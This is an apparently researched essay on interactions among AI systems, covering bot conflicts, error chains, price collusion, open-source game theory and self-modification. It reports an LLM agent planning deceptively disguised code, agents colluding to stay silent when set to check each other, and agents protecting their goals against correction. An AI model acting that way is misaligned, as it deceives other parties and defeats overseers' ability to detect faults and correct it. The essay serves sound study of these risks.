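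Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined what the bots were doing and concluded that most of these "fights" were not real conflicts. In a typical case from February 2009, an editor changed the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old page that redirected readers to the article. Months later another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This appears in the data as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to update redirects after editors disagreed about the dash.

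Geiger and Halfaker sorted reverts from seven language editions by type, using the summaries that bots leave with their edits. They estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts between bots on articles were real conflicts, and at most 4%. Their classification is much better evidence than the raw counts. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves noted that most of the disagreement came from bots that maintain links between languages.

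In one of the remaining conflicts, Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's name. FrescoBot shortened such links. The two went back and forth 41 times from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. Both programs worked as built, and their developers did not disagree about how the lists should look.

In another case, changing one bot's instructions put it in conflict with a bot whose instructions had stayed the same. An administrator told Cydebot to move articles about Super Nintendo games into a category with a longer name, but forgot to change the page that gave RussBot its instructions. RussBot moved all the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again.

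Edit summaries can also hide a conflict. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references while its summaries still described the edits as rescuing them. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted the same material again, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. This was an ordinary malfunction, but anyone who relied on CyberBot II's summaries would have missed it.

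### Errors that build up along a chain

Systems can do harm together even without feedback. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After every rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

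On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers (0.96 × 0.943<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.60). An editor who compared any version with the previous one would probably have found it acceptable. The loss builds up because each rewrite starts from the previous version, so a dropped fact is unlikely to come back.

Some of the loss follows from the instructions, because a humorous version for teenagers can reasonably leave out details. The models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably lose less per step. But even if each system preserved 99% of the information it received, a chain of eight would preserve only about 92%.

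Another experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that training a system to do better at a narrow task can make it worse at working with others. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. On a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming from behind, the two copies blocked its path in 31 of 40 runs, although each followed its own rule correctly. Two copies without the special training blocked it in only 2 of 40. The simulation was text-based and allowed only a handful of moves, and the researchers warn that it may not reflect real driving.

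### When the systems learn

Most of the systems described so far followed fixed rules. A system that learns adjusts its behaviour according to results. This can create new bad loops, even though it might seem to offer a way out of them. New loops can arise because many learning methods assume that the surroundings stay roughly the same while the system learns, which is false if they include another learner.

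Consider a bank's fraud detector and a program that fraudsters use to choose their targets. Let *x* be how far the detector has shifted its attention towards large payments, and *y* how far the fraud has shifted towards them, both measured from a point of balance. Suppose the detector does best when *x* = 2*y*, because it should look where the fraud is. The fraudsters do best when *y* = −2*x*, because they should go where the detector isn't looking. In each round, both learners move a fraction η of the way to whatever is currently best for them:

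*x*′ = *x* + η(2*y* − *x*)

*y*′ = *y* + η(−2*x* − *y*)

If the fraudsters never changed, the detector would close a fraction η of the remaining gap every round and settle down, for any η between 0 and 1. The same is true of the fraudsters if the detector never changed. When both learn, each round multiplies *x*² + *y*², the squared distance from the balance point, by

(1 − η)² + 4η²

With η = 0.2 this equals 0.80, so the two spiral inwards and settle. With η = 0.5 it equals 1.25, and they spiral outwards, each adjusting to a target that the other has just moved. Since attention cannot shift without limit, they would end up in a cycle. The switch from settling to cycling happens at η = 0.4.

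Hammond and colleagues describe the same thing in Q-learning, a widely used method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learner is certain to find the best policy, but several learning together can cycle and never settle. Cycles aren't always harmful, but they can undo a property that designers were relying on. In a second-price auction, for instance, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Paes Leme and colleagues showed in 2024 that when automated bidders learn in such auctions, their bids may not settle at those values.

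Joint learning can also become chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. If a difference of one part in a million doubles every round, after 20 rounds it is as large as the quantity being measured. A test run of a chaotic group therefore doesn't predict its next run in any detail. In some families of games, chaos becomes typical as the number of learners grows.

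These results come mostly from small, abstract games with simple learners, where the mathematics is manageable. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in leading AI systems. The closest example they mention is a 2023 demonstration by Stanislav Fort, who connected GPT-4's vision model and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a loop. Depending on the first input, the outputs either stayed stable or drifted away, even though neither model was learning.

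### High prices without an agreement

Even when learning systems settle into stable behavior, that behavior can be harmful. The best-studied example is pricing, where competing programs may learn to keep prices high without being told to or exchanging messages.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day when both charge a high price and $6 a day when both charge a low one. A seller earns $15 on the day it undercuts its rival. If the rival always responds with two days of low prices, undercutting brings in $15 + $6 + $6 = $27 over three days, whereas staying at the high price brings in $30. A program that learns from profits alone can discover that undercutting earns less, and it needs no information from its rival beyond the rival's prices.

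Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated Q-learning sellers reach prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. From outside, this looks like a cartel enforcing an agreement, but the sellers had no agreement.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations in 2020 and found that profit margins rose by 9% after stations with local competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm, as you would expect if the interaction between algorithms caused the rise. Hammond and colleagues read these results as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. That seems a little too confident, because Assad and colleagues had to infer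 which stations used an algorithm from sudden changes in how they set prices.

There are two main criticisms of the simulations. One is that high prices don't necessarily come from programs learning to punish price cuts. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that programs can also stop trying alternatives too early and get stuck at a price that happens to be high. Customers pay the same either way, but the two causes need different remedies. The other criticism is that the results depend on details of the simulated market. For example, Cartea and colleagues found in 2022 that making sellers choose from fewer, more widely spaced prices can hinder collusion. Hammond and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and judged that nearly all the work was either speculative or limited to simple settings.

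The question has become more pressing with language models, because they don't need a long period of trial and error in each new market. Fish and colleagues (2024) had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market, and these agents also reached prices above the competitive level. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small differences in wording affected how high the prices went. An edit to a few lines of text can therefore change the result for a whole market. These agents are similar to the retailer's price setter in that they have a narrow role and are quite capable at it. Whether such an outcome counts as an emergent goal is a separate question.

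### When the multipliers can change

In the book-price case, the numbers 0.9983 and 1.270589 never changed, so anyone who knew both could have predicted the outcome. Self-modification lets a system change such numbers. Learning already does this to some extent, but the learning method and its settings, such as η, stay fixed. A system that can edit its own code can change those as well.

The retailer has a loop of its own, which runs from forecasts to prices to sales and back to forecasts. Suppose that for every 1% by which the forecast is above normal, the price setter adds α% to the price. For every 1% increase in price, customers buy β% less. And for every 1% change in sales, the forecaster changes its next forecast by γ%. A forecast that is wrong by *e* in one week then leads to an error in the next week of

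*e*′ = −αβγ*e*

The minus sign means the error switches between too high and too low from week to week. The size of the error depends on the loop gain, αβγ. When the firm first tests the three systems together, α is 0.5, β is 2 and γ is 0.8, so the loop gain is 0.8 and errors die away.

The code optimiser then makes two edits to save computing time. It shortens the price setter's instructions and drops a sentence about changing prices gradually, which raises α to 0.6. It also has the forecaster read fewer weeks of past sales, so the latest week counts for more and γ rises to 0.95.

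| Version | Loop gain | Size of a 10% forecasting error after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 0.80 | 1.7% |
| Only the price setter edited | 0.96 | 7.2% |
| Only the forecaster edited | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| Both edited | 1.14 | 28.5% |

The loop stays stable after either edit alone, but both edits together make it unstable, and prices and sales swing further every week. The numbers are invented, but the same effect can occur in any loop whose gain is the product of several factors, each of which looks harmless when someone tests it with the others at their old values.

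The usual way of testing such edits would not catch the problem. The code optimiser would most likely run a new version of the forecaster on past sales records and compare its predictions with what customers bought. Those customers were responding to the old prices, and the records stay the same whatever the new version predicts. The test therefore leaves out the feedback loop and can't measure its gain. Measuring the gain would require running all three systems together on live customers.

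A long series of small edits could have the same effect. If each one raised the loop gain by 2%, a loop that started at 0.8 would pass 1 on the twelfth edit. There is some reason to expect this at the retailer, because edits that save computing time could cut back on averaging over many weeks, double-checking and moving in small steps, all of which tend to keep loops stable. But updating prices less often would also save computing time, and it would give people longer to notice a swing. If the price setter could edit its own code, it might also lower α once the swings began to reduce its profit.

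The fraud example shows why that kind of self-correction is difficult. The two learners still settle if only one raises η from 0.2 to 0.5, but they cycle if both do. Each owner could test the faster version against the other's current program, see the pair settle, and deploy it on the same day as the other owner, which would start the cycling.

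## What changes when systems can read each other's code?

The pricing programs, trading programs and Wikipedia bots in the previous section could observe only each other's past actions. A program that reads another program's code can sometimes predict what the other will do and base its own choice on that prediction. Theorists have studied this mainly through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

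Suppose the retailer's forecaster and a supplier's forecaster exchange predictions once, before a holiday season. Each can send an honest prediction (cooperate) or one slanted in its owner's favour (defect). The table shows the points each owner earns, with the retailer's first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Retailer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

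If the supplier is honest, the retailer earns 5 by slanting its prediction and 3 by being honest. If the supplier slants, the retailer earns 1 by slanting and 0 by being honest. The retailer earns more by slanting in either case, and the same is true for the supplier, so both slant and earn 1, though both would earn 3 if they were both honest. This outcome, mutual defection, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Pricing programs can avoid a similar outcome because they interact every day and can punish a price cut, but these two forecasters interact only once.

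### Programs as moves

In an open-source game, an owner's only move is its choice of program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A pair of programs (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if neither owner gains by replacing only its own program:

*U*<sub>1</sub>(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*<sub>1</sub>(*p*′, *q*) and *U*<sub>2</sub>(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*<sub>2</sub>(*p*, *q*′)

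for every possible replacement *p*′ or *q*′, where *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the two owners' payoffs. This looks like the ordinary definition of an equilibrium, but replacing *p* can now change what *q* does, because *q* reads *p*. An owner who switches to a defecting program may therefore lose the other side's cooperation at the same moment.

The simplest program that uses its access to the opponent's code is CliqueBot. It cooperates if that code exactly matches its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 points each. An owner who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1 point, because CliqueBot defects, so the pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium.

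Exact matching is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, or writing one copy in Python and the other in C++, is enough to make both defect. Self-modification makes the problem much worse. If the retailer and the supplier both used CliqueBot, and the retailer's code optimiser deleted a blank line from its copy, both firms would drop from 3 points to 1.

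Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither owner can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, summarised in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, which says that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure by itself. In one such outcome of the forecasting example, the retailer is always honest and the supplier is honest three times in four, for average payoffs of 2.25 and 3.5 respectively. Open code makes many more outcomes stable, but the players still have to settle on one.

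### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

A less fragile program would look at what the opponent does and ignore how its code is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses this program, building on a version without a length limit in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

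No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as DupocBot's proof system proves only true statements. If the opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so DupocBot finds none and defects. A proof of cooperation is easy to find when the opponent is a program that always cooperates.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, provided *k* is large enough. This result is much less obvious, because each program seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on without end. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

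The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "both DupocBots cooperate". If *P* has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The proof system can prove this if-then statement from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. Both programs therefore find a proof of *P* and cooperate.

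The theorem's proof takes only a few steps. It uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *S* has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Standard methods in logic can produce such a sentence.

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The proof system can then prove *S*, and can also prove that *S* has a proof.
2. Those two facts together give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs find that proof, so they do cooperate.
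4. Therefore, if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what *S* asserts, so the reasoning so far is a proof of *S*.
5. Since *S* now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to imagine the other imagining it. A single finite argument that refers to itself replaces the endless chain.

The argument works just as well for bad outcomes. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's, because a proof that both will defect would also make them do so. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from rules like CupodBot's to rules like DupocBot's.

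### Why the length limit matters

Any real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and where it stops can decide the outcome. A CupodBot limited to proofs of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because even proving that this program defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two DupocBots with too low a limit find no proof that the other will cooperate, so both defect.

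Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Nobody yet has a practical figure for how high it must be. Levine (2026) lists finding one as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and proposes to start by tabulating the smallest limit at which particular pairs of programs cooperate.

Search time is a separate obstacle. The simplest version of DupocBot tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 50 different characters, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of length 100, far too many for any computer to check. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds in any search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. However, someone must work out that proof in advance for this pair of programs, and editing either program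 may invalidate the proof.

Another approach is for each program to run the other's code and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so designers have each one skip the simulation with a small probability. If that probability is 5% and the program cooperates whenever it skips, the chain of simulations lasts 20 levels on average and ends in cooperation, which every level above then copies. Levine notes that supporters of this method consider it more robust than proofs. However, a program that always defects can exploit it 5% of the time, when the other program skips the simulation and cooperates.

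Whatever search method it uses, DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that the other program will cooperate. It therefore treats a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to verify the same way as a hostile one. If an edit made the retailer's forecaster cheaper to run but harder to analyse, the forecaster could lose the supplier's cooperation even if it remained just as honest.

### How language models use each other's code

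Proofs of this kind are feasible for short programs, but not for a language model with billions of weights. Language models can still read a program and predict what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then checked the answers by running the code.

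The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced nearly all names with random strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better.

An 88% success rate is far from a proof, but in principle it could support cooperation. Suppose two programs each cooperate only if a model judges the other to be a cooperator of the same kind, and the model is right 88% of the time. Each owner then earns about 2.87 points on average, close to the full 3. An owner who substitutes a program that always defects earns 5 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88 = 1.48, and so earns less by cheating. But a cheat would write its program to fool the judge, and accuracy on strategies that nobody wrote to deceive is weak evidence of how often the judge would catch such a program. If it caught them less than about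 53% of the time, cheating would become the better choice.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two agents, both running on the model Kimi-K2, write and rewrite programs that played a game against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a plan in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing the next version, each agent could read the opponent's last program and the full record of play. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. The researchers repeated the whole process ten times for each pairing.

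One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. The three kinds of agent differed only in their instructions.

| Kind of agent | Instruction | Typical programs |
|---|---|---|
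| Payoff-maximising | Maximise your score | A mixture of defence and attempts to exploit |
| Cooperative | Maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deception | Mostly defences against the opponent's last program, with some copying |
| Deceptive | Maximise your score, and mislead the opponent where this helps | The most attempts to exploit, and nearly all the feints |

GPT-4o sorted the programs into these types, so the last column depends on its judgement.

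All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. Cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two kinds. Payoff-maximising agents were strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game.

To see which kind would spread, the researchers put the average payoffs into a standard model of evolution called replicator dynamics. If a kind makes up a share *x* of the population and earns an average of *f*, while the population as a whole earns an average of *m*, its share changes at the rate

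d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *m*)

so kinds that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Which one wins therefore depends on the starting mixture. This is less reassuring than the finding that deception paid poorly in individual pairings.

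The experiment comes closer to the four conditions than any purely theoretical work. The agents had one role each, were capable programmers, read each other's code and rewrote their own. The experiment is weaker evidence about code reading itself, because the agents met repeatedly. Their programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat doesn't require access to code, so repeated play probably explains much of the cooperation.

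In the ninth stage of a Coin Game run, one agent planned to write a program that would mislead its readers. The program would predict the opponent's next move exactly, while the agent would describe it as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic" and use a decoy function and harmless-looking names. But the finished program had no decoy or misleading comments, and anyone who followed its main loop could see the prediction step.

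In a smaller test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot's rule. The agents in each pair wrote their programs separately, yet 85.5% of all moves were cooperative. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at the start, so similarity may not explain all of the cooperation.

### What happens when programs see only part of each other

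Real systems rarely get a complete view of each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study what happens when that view is partial. To make the theory of proof-searching programs more rigorous, they first wrote it out in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months.

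The checking settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any valid proof about such programs into another valid proof of the same length. The two must therefore make opposite choices, and since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it defects while CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot's owner earns 5 and CupodBot's owner earns 0.

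Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which stated that a program called DIMCID would cooperate with one that always cooperates. For large enough search limits, DIMCID defects against everything. If specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, owners of larger programs should not expect to predict from the code how they will interact. Of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, 9 remain undecided because they depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

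Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the opponent's code. A program cooperates if the programs it would be willing to cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, called its caution. Suppose the supplier's program has a caution of 0.8 and assigns a 50% chance that the retailer submitted DupocBot, 35% that it submitted a program that always cooperates, and 15% that it submitted one that always defects. The first two total 0.85, so the supplier's program cooperates. It may now lose by cooperating, because the retailer's program could be the one that always defects.

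The level of transparency, *t*, is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removes. At *t* = 0 the program learns nothing, and at *t* = 1 it knows which program it faces. The experiment used eight programs and raised *t* in steps of 0.01. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, which rank the outcomes in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as *t* increased. In one version, with a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at *t* = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the switch came at *t* = 0.14, or at *t* = 0.07 when the information was about the programs' text instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the switching point, populations settled on defection,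 except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

These results come from eight very short programs, and some depend on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but the shift no longer happened at a single point. The general pattern therefore matters more than the exact thresholds. Programs could cooperate without full transparency, and a small increase in transparency sometimes changed the outcome completely.

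### When cooperation is collusion

In these games, "cooperate" only means choosing the action that is better for both players, and customers and owners are not players. If the retailer's price setter and a competitor's price setter play the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means keeping prices high. The learning programs in the previous section needed repeated encounters and punishments to sustain high prices. Two DupocBots could keep prices high in their first encounter, and a regulator looking for price wars and punishments would find none.

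The same problem arises when one system supervises another. Suppose the retailer asks two agents to check each other's edits and rewards each for reporting faults in the other's work. Each agent does best by reporting the other without being reported, but both may prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the retailer wants both agents to defect by reporting. Duclaux and colleagues have such cases in mind when they treat cooperation in their experiments as collusion. They point to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Levine is similarly concerned that agents able to read each other may reach agreements that people can neither match nor detect.

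Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner emphasise a benefit of open code, that auditors can read it too. Both points can be right, because letting systems read each other's code and letting people read it are separate choices. The retailer could let its staff read both checkers' code while hiding each checker's code from the other. This becomes difficult when one system is a code optimiser, which must read the others' programs to do its job.

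### When the program can change after someone has read it

All the results so far assume that the program a player reads is the one that runs. The researchers' software guaranteed this in the experiment with Kimi-K2, but two firms would have no such guarantee by default. The retailer could show the supplier a DupocBot, wait for the supplier's program to verify it and commit to cooperating, and then run a program that defects, earning 5 points instead of 3.

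Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that if neither player randomises its choice of program, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, so disclosing a program achieves nothing if its owner can swap it undetected.

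Accidental changes threaten cooperation less than deliberate ones. Let *r* be the chance that an edit makes the retailer's program defect after the supplier has checked it. The supplier expects 3(1 − *r*) points from cooperating and 1 from refusing, so it should cooperate if *r* is below two thirds. If the edits come from a code optimiser that sometimes breaks the forecaster while cutting costs, *r* could be fairly low. But if the retailer benefits from the change and can hide it, the supplier should assume *r* is close to 1.

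One solution is for both owners to give their programs to a neutral operator who runs them unaltered. Tennenholtz assumed a similar arrangement in 2004, with both programs running on a shared computer. Everyone then has to trust the operator, though cryptographic methods can reduce that need. For example, they can let the supplier check that the running file has the same digital fingerprint as the file it read. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that decentralised systems for making such commitments bring their own security risks. Firms may also refuse to disclose their code, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) lists the need for disclosure among the practical weaknesses of conditional commitments.

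A fingerprint of a language-model agent's scaffold would miss most of what determines the agent's behaviour. The fingerprint would also have to cover the model's weights, but most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied use closed models, whose weights the firm deploying the agent never sees. The model's provider could change the agent's behaviour without changing the firm's own code.

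Self-modification also gives the other side more to inspect. A proof that the retailer's forecaster is honest gives the supplier little assurance if the code optimiser may later replace the forecaster. The supplier would need to examine the forecaster, the optimiser, and the permissions that connect them. If the optimiser can rewrite itself, the proof must hold for every version it might become. As with the Gödel machine, such a proof is almost never available for a system of realistic size.

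The retailer could freeze the forecaster, but then the forecaster would stop improving. Freezing only the part that sends the prediction would not be enough, because the part that makes the prediction could still be edited to slant it, and the sending part would transmit the result unchanged.

Critch and colleagues see self-modification more favourably. They argue that software able to repair itself can install a rule like DupocBot's and then reveal its new code, which would let it reach better outcomes than ordinary game theory allows. People can't rewrite their motives and let others inspect them. The two views are compatible if the system gives up some of its power to change itself. The retailer's code optimiser could install the cooperative rule and, in the same edit, remove its permission to alter that rule. The commitment then lasts only as long as nobody can restore the permission.

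If the two firms trade every week, they can check each other's code before each exchange and stop cooperating after a breach. This is more practical than a permanent freeze, but it relies mainly on the value of future trade, which could support cooperation even if neither firm could read the other's code.

### Threats and the race to commit first

Systems that can make binding commitments can also make binding threats. Suppose the retailer and the supplier have saved 10 points by working together, and neither gets any unless they agree how to divide them. The retailer submits a program that rejects any division giving it less than 9. If the supplier's program reads this and treats the commitment as binding, it accepts 1 point because the alternative is none. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a player in human bargaining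 can gain by binding itself irreversibly.

Letting players simulate each other can have the same effect. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Kovařík and colleagues found in 2023 that simulation can help when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation but can leave players worse off in other games by making new threats possible.

In the bargaining example, whoever commits first has the advantage. Both owners therefore have a reason to commit early, even before reading the other's program or thinking the matter through. If both commit to demanding 9 points, they get nothing. Systems that can rewrite themselves within seconds could reach this outcome before anyone at either firm knew a negotiation had started.

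With more players, the order in which they commit matters in less obvious ways. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which one player can force a second to comply by threatening it. If a third player commits beforehand to retaliate against that threat, the threat fails. If the third player can commit only after the others, the first can choose a commitment that ignores retaliation, because any retaliation would come too late to change the others' commitments.

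The supplier can weaken such threats by submitting a program that rejects anything below 5 points, whatever the retailer's program contains. A retailer that learns of this rule before committing to its own gains nothing by demanding 9, but the rule doesn't help if the retailer learns of it later. Another way is to require both sides to submit their programs at the same time, as the standard open-source game does, which removes the advantage of going first. This doesn't settle which division is fair, and two programs that insist on different divisions will still fail to agree.

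The supplier's program could also avoid reading the retailer's code, since a threat can't influence a program that never learns of it. But the supplier would then lose the kind of cooperation that DupocBot achieves, which depends on reading the other program's code.

Another proposal would reduce the damage when bargaining fails. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on "safe Pareto improvements", in which the owners change their systems' available actions and incentives so that no owner ends up worse off, without having to predict how the systems will play. For example, both firms might agree that a refusal delays a delivery by a day instead of cancelling it, while their systems keep bargaining as if a refusal would cancel it. Threats would then work as before, but carrying one out would do less harm. Both firms would need to be sure that neither system could remove that instruction.

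## Do goals and safeguards last when systems change themselves and each other?

A system that can edit all of its own code can also edit the part that defines its goal. One simple argument is that a capable agent would leave that part alone. Suppose the retailer's price setter, which aims for profit, considers aiming for the number of items sold instead. It would judge the change by its current goal, profit. A program that aimed only to sell as many items as possible would sell them at a loss, so the price setter would reject the change.

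The Gödel machine follows this reasoning by design, since it judges every rewrite by its current utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued more broadly that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless their designers prevent it. This tendency would protect bad goals as well as good ones. If the firm forgot to count returned goods when it defined profit, the price setter would have the same reason to resist the correction.

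### Which agents leave their goals alone

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an ordinary action, and the utility function or decision rule that its next version will use. It can make any modification at any time. Each step brings a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, so the total is

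*u*<sub>1</sub> + γ*u*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*u*<sub>3</sub> + …

The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

The model has three kinds of agent, which differ in how they work out what a rewrite is worth.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Version it expects to act in the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
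| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose the price setter earns a utility of 0.6 a day and could switch to a utility function that gives every outcome a 1. After the switch it would have no reason to set good prices, and from the second day it would earn only 0.2 a day by its original utility function. A hedonistic agent values switching at 10 and keeping its goal at 6, so it switches. An ignorant agent expects to go on setting prices as before, so it values both options at 6. A realistic agent values switching at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.4, which is less than 6, so it keeps its goal.

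Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original goal. In 2012, Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal agent never modifies itself, which left open whether other optimal agents might make harmful changes.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the theorem. The agent must judge the future by its present utility function, predict how a rewrite will change its later behaviour, and have a utility function that does not itself favour rewriting. Not all common learning methods meet these conditions. Q-learning, for instance, values each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards, so it ignores the effect of a rewrite on later choices.

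The theorem also covers only the changes that an agent makes to itself. At the retailer, the code optimiser edits the price setter. Even a perfectly realistic code optimiser would protect only its own goal of low running costs, and would treat the price setter's goal as more code to make cheaper to run.

### When another system can read the rewrite

Another assumption, that an agent's self-modifications do not affect what it observes, matters more in a group of systems. Everitt and colleagues call it mainly technical, and it is reasonable if nothing outside the agent can see its code. It fails once another system reads the code and responds to it.

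The two forecasters from the previous section each earn 3 points if both are honest and 1 if both slant their predictions. If only one slants, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The retailer's forecaster aims to earn as many points as possible for the retailer. Suppose the supplier's forecaster reads that goal before the exchange, works out what the retailer's forecaster will do, and is honest only if it expects honesty in return. It finds that the retailer's forecaster would slant its prediction whatever the other does, so it slants too, and the retailer earns 1 point.

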